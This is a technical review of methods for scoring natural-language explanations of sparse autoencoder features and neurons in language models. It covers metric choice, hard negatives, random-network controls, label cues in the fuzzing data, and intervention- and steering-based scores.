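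Results for one image classifier show what makes the task hard. At first the list contained only the classifier's 1,000 classes. The team then added 400 broader categories, with a unit for each, and finally replaced the true labels with those from SigLIP, the image-matching model:

| Metric | 1,000 classes | Broader categories added | The same, with SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
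| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

All of these formulas were adequate when the wrong answers were unrelated classes. They differed only when some of the wrong answers were concepts that were nearly right.

Cosine similarity can change when a constant is added to every activation, a weakness that these results don't show. When the team added 1 to every activation in another model, the cosine similarity result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics stayed the same. Autoencoder features are less exposed to this problem because they are zero when inactive, but correlation avoids it altogether.

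### Harder negatives

Researchers can use texts that nearly fit a feature as the non-activating examples, or negatives, instead of testing thousands of random texts. One way to find them is to take texts that activate similar features. EleutherAI used the ten texts that most strongly activated each of a feature's ten nearest neighbours, and balanced accuracy in detection fell from over 80% to about chance. Accuracy rose again when the negatives came from more distant neighbours.

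A balanced accuracy at chance means the scorer accepted the neighbours' texts as often as the feature's own. The explanations may have been that vague, but the test also didn't exclude neighbours' texts that activated the feature itself. Whenever the scorer correctly accepted one of these, the test counted it as an error, so the drop exaggerates how vague the explanations were by an unknown amount.

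McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a score that avoids this problem by requiring the feature itself to be inactive on the negatives. For a feature f and its k most similar features g, the score is

S = (1/k) Σ P(J(t⁺) > J(t⁻))

Here t⁺ is a text that activates f but not g, t⁻ is one that activates g but not f, and J is the judge's probability, given f's explanation, that f is active. An explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

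McCann argues that such explanations are common. Among 722 features that people had labelled, 82% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". These figures overstate the problem for any single autoencoder because they combine two language models and many layers, and features in different layers can share a label that is correct for each.

With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, McCann estimates that the score takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. That seems too high, since the 32 pairs involve 64 judgements, while the full detection test of Paulo and colleagues uses 200 texts per feature. Finding the neighbours could take more compute, since an autoencoder with 131,000 features has about 8.6 billion pairs to compare. For the closest pairs, few texts may activate one feature without the other. McCann has not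 yet tried the score with a language model as judge.

Negatives can also come from similar sentences. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that these negatives were better at exposing faulty explanations. This method could find a sentence about a bus stop even if no neighbouring feature responds to bus stops.

A computer can search the whole collection for text that matches an explanation about wording. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned explanations into regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. About half the features had explanations with an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the other explanations were too broad to varying degrees. Running a search pattern on millions of texts takes almost no compute, so this method can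 measure precision at natural frequencies, but a pattern can't represent an explanation such as "sarcasm".

When a test includes hard negatives, the score depends on their share. In the worked example, suppose a share h of the negatives comes from the 100 texts that fit the broad explanation, and none of the other negatives fits it. Balanced accuracy is then 1 − h/2, which is 0.95 if a tenth of the negatives are hard and 0.5 if all of them are. Larger autoencoders are likely to have closer neighbours, which would make their tests harder. Random negatives probably bias the comparison in favour of larger autoencoders. Reporting results separately for random and hard negatives would avoid mixing these effects in one number.

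### Imperfect labels and unfamiliar units

Both label tests use correct labels, but a real scorer makes mistakes. Suppose the 10-text feature has a perfect explanation, but the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of the inactive texts. That produces about 100 false positives, so F1 is again 0.17 and the correlation 0.30. The metrics that pass the tests therefore can't distinguish a broad explanation from a scorer that makes occasional mistakes. This may be why the SigLIP labels in the image classifier removed most of the advantage that F1 and correlation had over AUC.

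The experiments also included no autoencoder features, which differ from the units tested. Most of those units were final-layer neurons or others trained to detect a labelled concept, so their correct explanations were known. For neurons in hidden layers, the team took the label with the highest IoU as correct. That label is only the best match on a fixed list, and choosing it by IoU favours IoU and F1, which always rank explanations in the same order.

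The team is therefore more confident in the label tests than in the rankings of concepts. The loss of sensitivity on rare concepts follows from the formulas and applies to any unit. It is an open question whether correlation would also be best at picking the right explanation for an autoencoder feature, because such a feature has no label to check against.

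## Control experiments: random networks and rules that never read the explanation

Researchers can also test a score in cases where it should be low. They have scrambled the language model's weights, kept parts of the autoencoder random, swapped explanations between features, and replaced the scorer with a rule that never reads the explanation. If the score stays high after one of these changes, it doesn't depend on what the change removed.

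### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
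| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | All the weights, as they stood before training |
| Re-randomised | All the weights, drawn from normal distributions with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, except for the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Noise | The input to the trained model: every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

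The autoencoders had 64 features per dimension of the model's activity, with 32 active at each token. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing, using AUC.

In the largest model, the average scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlap, while the noise version stays near chance. The paper plots these averages without listing them, but its examples indicate the scale. Sixteen randomly chosen features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.85. Four features from early layers of the noise version scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

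Scores were lower with random weights than with trained weights in the smallest Pythia model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues, in which scores separated random from trained weights well in a one-layer model. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million didn't change the pattern in the two models where the team tried it.

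### Why a random network has features for single tokens

Even in a random network, a token starts from the same vector each time it occurs. Suppose a list of activities x is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse coefficients z unchanged, so an autoencoder can still find a sparse description. The noise version removes this structure because tokens no longer have their own vectors. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activity sparser than the input. They leave open whether preserving the input's sparsity or increasing it matters more in language models.

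The example features from randomised models are mostly of this simple kind. One is active on "tasks" and another on "small". A third is active on "Stark" in "Tony Stark", "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions", although the explainer described it as active on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

To measure how far a feature depends on single tokens, the team took its strongest texts and computed the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token v. The entropy of these shares is

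H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

A feature's token entropy is zero if the feature is only ever active on one token. Average entropy rises from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomised models it is usually lower and doesn't rise in this way. Features that are active on more tokens tend to score lower in randomised models, while trained models also have features that are active on many tokens and still score high.

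One such feature, in layer 16 of the trained model, appears to respond to house numbers in European addresses. Its explanation mentions only numbers used as identifiers, counters or reference values, which is far too broad, yet it scored 0.96.

### Is the score wrong about these features?

A feature that is active only on the word "tasks" is easy to understand, and an explanation that names the word deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may be accurately describing the little that a random network does. On this view, the score is accurate for the feature, but a high average score is not evidence that the model learned any computation.

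The reply works for single features, where the score only has to show that the explanation fits. It is less useful for comparing autoencoders by their average scores, because having more single-token features could raise an autoencoder's average. These features are about the easiest case for fuzzing, since the correct marks fall on the same word every time.

Comparing only features with similar entropy would remove part of this problem, but entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. A feature active on ten spellings of one name has fairly high entropy, and so do the meaningless features of the noise version. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary.

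### An untrained autoencoder on a trained model

Paulo and colleagues ran the opposite control. They kept the trained Gemma 2 9B and left the autoencoder untrained, with 131,072 random directions as its encoder and the same directions as its decoder. Only the 50 largest activations at each token counted. They also scored random explanations. The medians were:

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
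| Trained autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Here the control scores close to chance, whereas the random networks scored close to the trained ones. The results differ because the control's features were untrained, while Heap and colleagues trained their autoencoders. A random direction overlaps slightly with the vectors of many tokens, so an untrained feature is active on unrelated texts that no short explanation covers. Training finds the directions that belong to single tokens, even when the network is random. The two results suggest that fuzzing can detect whether an autoencoder fits the activity it was trained on, but often not whether that activity contains anything the language model learned.

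### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried cases in between. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and held one part at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
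- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide what a feature responds to stay random. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini explained 200 features per autoencoder and, for each feature, classified 100 texts, half of which activated it. For the BatchTopK design, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

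Detection depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In the soft-frozen version, the encoder is free to learn, so its features are not random in the respect being tested. The 0.88 is therefore unsurprising and a less serious problem for the score than it looks.

The limit of 0.8 also leaves more freedom than it seems to. A direction of length 1 that starts at u can move to

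0.8u + 0.6v

where v is any direction at right angles to u. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can reach about 0.6 with almost any direction it needs. The paper calculates that a given concept's direction has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within the limit of any feature. That rules out an exact match but not a useful partial one. A stricter limit of 0.95 would leave at most 0.31, but the paper's comparison of limits doesn't include the interpretability score.

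The frozen encoder is the fairer test of random features, and most of its features score poorly, as do most in the untrained autoencoder. The frozen encoder does somewhat better, since only a quarter of the features in Paulo and colleagues' untrained autoencoder scored above 0.60. Its features may score higher because training can raise a feature's threshold until only the texts that activate it most strongly, and are most alike, remain.

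The gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is also somewhat uncertain, because the interpretability scores come from a single run. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages over 200 features has a standard error of 0.01. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation rather than of autoencoders. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three baselines and report the gaps, which is a sensible precaution regardless of one's view of the soft-frozen decoder.

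### Counting the marks

All these controls keep the language model that judges the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen replaced that model with explanation-free rules, which answer each item based on how the software built it. They can use token positions, the marks and which text a token belongs to, but not the words or the explanation.

The main test used 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 activating texts, with marks on the active tokens, and 5 non-activating texts, with marks on arbitrary ones. The two kinds differ in how many marks they carry:

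1. In an activating text, the software marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text.
2. For the non-activating texts, it counts every active token in the activating texts, including the weak ones, takes the average and rounds up. Each non-activating text gets that number of marks.

Suppose a feature is active on four tokens in a typical text, but only two of them reach 30% of the peak. The activating texts then have about two marks each, and the non-activating texts have four. Over all the GPT-2 runs, activating texts averaged 1.9 marks and non-activating texts averaged 3.6. A rule that is given the number of marks in a feature's non-activating texts, and labels an item as activating whenever its number of marks is different, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that had scored these runs, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, reached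 0.838.

The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses a number taken from the feature's activations. A weaker version, which uses only the marks in a run and outputs yes for every item with fewer marks than the maximum, scored 0.905. Chen found this version after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. The evidence on Gemma 2 2B is more limited, with 27 runs for 12 features. There, the rule that uses the number scored 0.981 against 0.794 for the language models, but the weaker version had no clear lead.

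Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks by rerunning the scoring software. The software also shuffles the items, and the rerun reproduced the stored order in all 2,030 runs examined. This makes errors in the reconstruction unlikely, although it is not certain which version of the software Neuronpedia was using at the time.

The current version of Delphi has a different cue of the same kind. It always marks the token at index 24 in a non-activating text of 32 tokens, while only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that answers yes unless that token is marked scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with a copy of Delphi's procedure. SAEBench avoids the problem because its detection test shows texts without marks.

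### The peak in the middle

In the stored GPT-2 texts, a token's position also helps predict where the feature is active. Neuronpedia cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, and the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. In simulation, a rule that predicts 1 for the middle token of every text and 0 elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

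A simplified case shows why the number is so high. If a feature is active only on the middle token of the 20 activating texts, always at the same strength, the rule finds all 20 active tokens but also wrongly marks the middle token in each of the other 5 texts. Its precision is 0.8 and its correlation is 0.89, close to the square root of the precision. Real features score lower because their activations vary in strength and extend to neighbouring tokens.

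The cue also helps in fuzzing, because activating texts nearly always have a mark in the middle. The software restarts its random number generator for each feature, so the marks on non-activating texts fall in the same places each time, almost never in the middle. A rule that answers yes when the ninth token has a mark gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The Gemma texts are 127 tokens long, and the activation can peak anywhere in them. The corresponding simulation rule has a correlation of 0.003 on these texts, and the fuzzing rule scores 0.552.

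### Finding the text or finding the token

A third cue comes from top-and-random sampling, where a scorer can raise its simulation score just by recognising the texts with strong activations. An exact formula in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* separates this credit from the credit for finding the right tokens:

r = r_within √((1 − η²)(1 − η̂²)) + r_between η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the true and predicted text averages is r_between, and r_within is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each text's average from its tokens' values.

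If a scorer predicts the same value for every token in a text, all the variance in its predictions lies between texts, so η̂ is 1, the first term vanishes and the score is r_between × η. The score can't exceed η, and it equals η when the scorer predicts each text's true average.

For 400 neurons from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL release, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulated activations averaged a correlation of 0.160. Predicting each text's average activation for all its tokens would therefore have beaten GPT-4. No real scorer knows these averages, so 0.288 is a ceiling for predictions that give every token in a text the same value. A rule that uses only the order of the texts in OpenAI's files comes close to this ceiling. The files list the five texts with the strongest activations first, and predicting 1 on those and 0 on the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't have used this cue because it wasn't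 shown the order.

GPT-4 had some success at finding the right tokens, with an average within-text correlation of 0.143, so a low score compared with η doesn't mean that it failed at this. Credit for choosing the right texts is also legitimate, because an explanation that names the subject of the strongest texts contains true information. But we can't tell from the total score alone which skill produced it.

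The split can change how we interpret a comparison of scorers. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On the same neurons and explanations, Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Of this lead, 0.027 came from differences between texts and 0.010 from differences between tokens within a text. With Spearman correlation, Jev had no lead.

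### Do the scorers use the cues?

A cue that could give away the answer matters little if it doesn't affect the scorer's judgments. To test whether such cues had an effect, Chen looked at activating texts where a cue points to the wrong answer. When an activating text had no mark in the middle, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted it 24 percentage points less often than other activating texts in the same run. Such texts may be harder to judge, but for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was under 4 points and could be due to chance, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of Gemini's result. Neither model was less likely to accept activating texts that had as many marks as the non-activating ones. The number of marks, which was the strongest cue, therefore seems to have had no effect on either scorer.

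A more direct test is to remove the cues and score again. If D is the total variation distance between the mark patterns on activating and non-activating texts, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap, no rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

(1 + D) / 2

Giving each non-activating text the marks of an activating one brings D close to 0. On these items, the counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the middle-token rule's from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 on the original items in a fresh run, and its score changed by −0.001 on the new ones (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so its score had not come from the marks.

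The provider had already withdrawn Gemini 2.0 Flash, the one scorer that seemed to follow a cue, so Chen replaced it with Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's score was 0.028 higher without the cues. This is weak evidence about Gemini, and the software couldn't parse a quarter of Gemma's replies.

Removing the cues also made little difference to a comparison of two autoencoders. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score 0.03 higher for Gemma 2 9B's autoencoder with 131,000 features than for the one with 16,000. In the new test with Llama, matching the marks changed the gap by 0.004, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015. However, the new test didn't reproduce the larger autoencoder's lead with either set of marks, so it can't confirm the published ranking.

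### Do the cues change the ranking of features?

For 49 GPT-2 features, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores on the stored texts with its scores on new 64-token texts, where the peak could fall anywhere. The two sets of scores had the correlation of 0.73 mentioned earlier. The stored scores also correlated at 0.51 with those of the middle-token rule, so features with sharply centred activations tended to score higher. Before the test, Chen had set a criterion for harm: the stored scores would have to correlate more strongly with the middle-token rule's scores than with the scores on new texts. The results did not meet this criterion.

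This result does not establish that the ranking is safe. To see whether the test could detect harm, Chen planted a cue by repeating the peak token in the middle of some texts. Jev's scores rose by 0.063, but the order of the features hardly changed. The test therefore had no reordering to detect, and how well it would detect one remains unknown.

The average score did fall, from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on the new ones, but the position cue does not seem to be the cause. When a further experiment varied text length and peak position separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while putting the peak in the middle lowered it by 0.006.

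A scorer trained on such texts is more likely to learn cues in them that reveal where a feature is active, whatever the explanation says. Chen trained a small language model to predict where GPT-2 features are active in the stored texts. It scored 0.526 on new features when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them. The second score is 83% of the first, so a high score from a scorer trained this way is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

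### Shuffled explanations

A shuffled-explanation control keeps the texts the same but gives the scorer the explanation of a different feature. On the new texts, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one, and the real explanation gave the higher correlation for 46 of the 49 features. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences between tokens within texts and 0.045 from differences between texts. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one.

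Activations on new texts of this kind are easy to compute incorrectly. GPT-2's input should start with a special marker, and without it the model's activity on the first token is extreme. When Chen recomputed the activations on the stored texts, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.08 without the marker and 0.98 with it.

Chen proposes two conditions that a score should meet before anyone uses it to judge an explanation. The scorer has to do better than all the explanation-free rules when they answer the same items, and it has to lose that lead when it gets a shuffled explanation. The first condition is hard to meet when the items have strong cues. Llama's score of 0.861 is well below the counting rule's 0.969, yet it stayed the same when the cues were removed. A scorer that reads the explanation and ignores the marks can still fail this condition because the items are badly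 built. Rebuilding the items is therefore more informative than requiring the scorer to beat the rule.

The second condition has the opposite weakness of being easy to meet. If the scorer gets "legal terms" as the explanation of the "stop" feature, it will answer no to nearly every item and score at chance, even if it would have used a cue to settle doubtful cases under the right explanation. So a low score with shuffled explanations shows that the scorer needs the explanation, but not that the cues add nothing. An explanation from a random feature is also a very weak baseline, because the broad explanation "stop" would beat it by a wide margin, just as the correct one would.

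## Scores based on changing the feature

All the scores so far compare an explanation with the texts that activate a feature. But a feature also affects the model's output, because its direction d, multiplied by its activation, is part of the activity that later layers turn into probabilities for the next token. The encoder determines when the feature is active and the decoder determines its direction, and training links the two only by requiring a good reconstruction. The explanation "stop" after "don't" or "won't" could therefore match the feature's activations perfectly and still leave open whether the feature makes "worrying", "until" or a full stop more likely to come next.

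### The "reputation" feature

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its detection score is only 0.6, because the texts that activate it share no simple property. The feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, which could be in a product review, a court report or an apology. To recognise such places, a scorer would have to predict the next word almost as well as Gemma does. The feature's effect on the output is much easier to describe, since the explainer only has to notice that the words it promotes are related.

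Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. They expect explanations of a feature's effects to become more useful as models improve, because the computation that leads to the feature may become too complex to summarise while its effects stay simple. These explanations also matter for steering, which means amplifying a feature to control what the model writes.

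### Intervention scoring

Intervention scoring measures how much easier it becomes to guess the explanation from the model's writing when researchers amplify the feature. Write z for the explanation, g for a text that the model generates normally, and i for one that it generates from the same prompt with the feature amplified:

S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)]

E is the average over prompts and generated texts, and p is the probability that a scorer assigns to the explanation after reading the text. If the scorer assigns the explanation "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after every normal text and 0.01 after every changed one, S is log 10, or about 2.3.

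Paulo and colleagues compute the score as follows:

1. They take 40 prompts from texts that activate the feature, spread over five levels of activation strength, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active.
2. For ten of the prompts, the explainer sees which next tokens gain the most probability when the feature is amplified, and summarises what the feature promotes.
3. For the other 30, Gemma writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each text followed by a statement that it contains an amplified amount of something, and gives the probability that the explanation comes next.

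Surprisal scoring uses the same relation in the other direction, since it measures the probability of a text given the explanation. By Bayes' rule,

log p(z | i) − log p(z) = log p(i | z) − log p(i)

so with perfectly consistent probabilities, S would be the average information that the explanation provides about the changed texts, minus the same average for the normal ones.

The formula also limits the credit for vague explanations, unlike detection with random texts. A log probability can't be higher than zero, so S can't exceed −E[log p(z | g)]. An explanation such as "words" is fairly probable after any text, so its maximum score is low.

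### Why the strength must be equal

A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature look interpretable, because the model then writes much the same thing after every prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength. They define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities without the intervention, p, and with it, p_I:

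D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / p_I(v)]

The sum runs over all tokens v, and D is zero if the intervention changes nothing. For each feature, a search adjusts the amplification until the average divergence is within 10% of a chosen target.

Suppose the word "reputation" normally has a 1% chance of coming next at each token, and amplifying the feature raises that chance at the expense of all other words in proportion:

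| Chance of "reputation" at each token | Divergence | Eight-token texts that contain the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 0 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.07 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.64 | over 99% |

The feature and the explanation are the same in every row, but the scorer's task is much easier in the last row. Without a fixed divergence, a difference between two features' scores could reflect only how strongly the researchers changed each feature.

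However, equal divergence requires stronger amplification for features with weak effects, perhaps far beyond their highest activations on ordinary text. Their scores then describe what the features can make the model write, which may differ from what they normally contribute.

### A correlation between two explanations

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. Many features that looked uninterpretable from their activating texts had effects that were easy to describe. The intervention score also passed two of the controls used for other scores, since shuffled explanations and features of an untrained autoencoder both scored lower.

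But the two methods scored different explanations. Fuzzing scored explanations written from texts that activate the feature, while intervention scoring used explanations written from the tokens the feature promotes. The negative correlation therefore suggests that a feature's effects can be easy to describe even when its triggers are hard to describe. It doesn't show whether an explanation that does well in fuzzing predicts the feature's effect badly. To find out, researchers would have to score the same explanation with both methods, as others have since done with different tests.

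The correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores also depends on the layer. Intervention scores are low throughout the early layers, probably because these layers are far from the output, and they vary too little there to correlate strongly with fuzzing scores. The correlation is also weak in layer 41, the model's last, but Paulo and colleagues consider the reason unclear.

### Faithfulness in FADE

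Puri and colleagues apply their fourth score, faithfulness, to the same explanations as clarity, responsiveness and purity. The model continues randomly chosen texts while the researchers set the feature to various multiples of its highest recorded activation. A language model then judges which continuations express the concept in the explanation. If R is the list of shares that do so, one for each multiple, and R₀ is the share with the feature set to zero, then

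faithfulness = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

For example, if the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the feature off and in 30% at the best multiple, faithfulness is 0.28 / 0.98, or about 0.29.

Of the four kinds of explanation the team compared, lists of the words that a feature promotes, which the team read from the model's output weights, had the highest average faithfulness score, at 0.29. The team's own explanations, based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, averaged 0.21, as did Neuronpedia's explanations and the lists of frequent words. The lists of promoted words had the lowest clarity of the four.

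The lead of 0.08 is not very secure. Elsewhere in the paper, what appear to be the same two sets of explanations from strongly activating texts score 0.17 for faithfulness instead of 0.21, while their other scores are unchanged. The faithfulness test must have differed somehow between the two comparisons, and that difference changed the score by 0.04, half the lead. Within the comparison of the four kinds of explanation, though, the test was presumably the same for all of them.

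Better descriptions of the triggers did not make the explanations more faithful. Adding 20 worked examples raised clarity, but faithfulness went only from 0.17 to 0.16. The choice of explainer mattered mainly among the less capable models. Explanations from the smallest Llama model scored 0.10 for faithfulness, while those from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.17.

Faithfulness takes the best result over all the multiples instead of holding the strength of the intervention constant, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the text still makes sense. If a large multiple makes the model repeat one word, a list that includes that word could get a perfect score, which would favour explanations read from the output weights. The score also misses features that suppress a concept, because it counts only increases.

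The comparison with neurons has a similar problem. Neurons in Gemma 2 2B had a faithfulness of only about 0.01, but the team changed each neuron by multiplying its current activation, so values near zero stayed near zero. The team set features to multiples of their maximum activation, which is often a much larger change.

### Picking out the right text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turn the causal test into a multiple-choice question. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature amplified at four levels, which gives 12 texts. They generate 12 texts in the same way for each of two randomly chosen features, setting the levels by divergence to keep the strengths comparable. GPT-4o mini then reads the explanation and picks which of the three sets matches it. The explanation passes if GPT-4o mini picks the right set, so random guessing would pass 33% of the time.

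The two other sets play the same role as random non-activating texts in detection, and they make the test just as easy. If a feature promotes words about naval battles, the explanation "war" will usually be enough to tell its texts from those of two unrelated features. A harder version would use features with similar effects.

The team compared explanations from three sources:

- **Strongest texts:** the explainer reads the texts that activate the feature most, as in the usual pipeline.
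- **Output weights:** the explainer reads the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses most when multiplied by the weights that turn the model's activity into next-token scores. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text.
- **Amplification:** the explainer reads the tokens whose scores change most when the team amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts.

The table shows what percentage of the explanations of Gemma 2 2B's features passed. In the input test, described earlier, sentences written from the explanation have to activate the feature more than neutral ones. Some of the autoencoders work on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Others work on the output of the MLP layers, which contain the neurons and add to that total.

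| Source of the explanation | Residual stream, input test | Residual stream, output test | MLP layers, input test | MLP layers, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 |
| Output weights | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| Amplification | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| All three, data combined | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| All three, explanations joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |

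Among explanations written from a single source, those from the strongest texts score highest on both input tests and lowest on both output tests. This is expected, since each source gives the explainer the kind of information its own test measures. In the residual stream, explanations from the output weights score within 7 points of those from the strongest texts on the input test, so what a feature promotes is often a good clue to what activates it. In the MLP layers, the gap is almost 30 points.

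Guessing inflates the output scores. If the judge recognises the right texts for a share k of the features and guesses for the rest, the pass rate is k + (1 − k)/3. Under this assumption, the 49.2% for the strongest texts corresponds to about 24% of the features, the 56.5% for the output weights to 35%, and the best combined result to 50%. For the MLP layers, the 35.1% for the strongest texts is within the margin of error of the 33.3% expected from guessing.

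### High simulation scores and weak effects

Huang, Geiger and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, before these tests existed, when they checked OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons by intervening on the neurons. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their explanations. An explanation could therefore have a high simulation score and still poorly predict what changing the neuron would do.

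Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fit this. They include explanations that Choi and colleagues had selected for their simulation scores from several candidates per neuron:

| Source of the explanation | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest texts | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Strongest texts, selected by simulation score | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Output weights | 71.2 | 45.8 |

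Choosing explanations by simulation score gave the best result on the input test, but beat ordinary explanations by only about 2 points on the output test. The input scores are high partly because neurons are seldom at exactly zero, so even an unrelated explanation should pass about half the time. A sparse feature, by contrast, often stays at zero on all ten sentences and so fails.

Results for single neurons may not carry over to autoencoder features. If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one neuron should have little effect even when its explanation is right.

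### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with better interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each, one for each combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

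For interpretability, they averaged the SAEBench score over 100 random features per autoencoder. For steering, they amplified the same features while the model answered instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

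A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so an answer that keeps repeating the concept and ignores the instruction scores zero. The team used five instructions to choose how strongly to amplify the feature and five others to score it.

Kendall's τ between the rankings of autoencoders by interpretability score and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

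The relation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, where τ was 0.54, and disappeared among those with 520 or more active features per token. When the team compared only autoencoders of similar sparsity and averaged τ over the six sparsity levels, the result was 0.17 and its interval included zero. Differences in sparsity may therefore account for part of the overall relation.

Most features steered poorly. The average steering scores were 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, which suggests that most answers got a zero on at least one point. The team therefore looked for features with a large effect on the next token. It measured how much amplification changes the log probability of the most likely token:

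ΔC = log p_max(before) − log p_max(after)

If the top token's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, ΔC is −0.69. Selecting features with extreme ΔC values in either direction roughly doubled the average steering score, to between 0.29 and 0.40. But the relation with interpretability was no longer clear, as τ fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

The result shows that an autoencoder's average interpretability score is a poor guide to how well its best features steer. It doesn't show whether interpretable features have an advantage among those that steer well, because each autoencoder keeps the interpretability score from its original 100 features, while the new steering score comes from a selected few. Those few could have high or low interpretability scores of their own. The team also tried several selections for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which makes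 the new steering scores depend partly on luck and would weaken any correlation.

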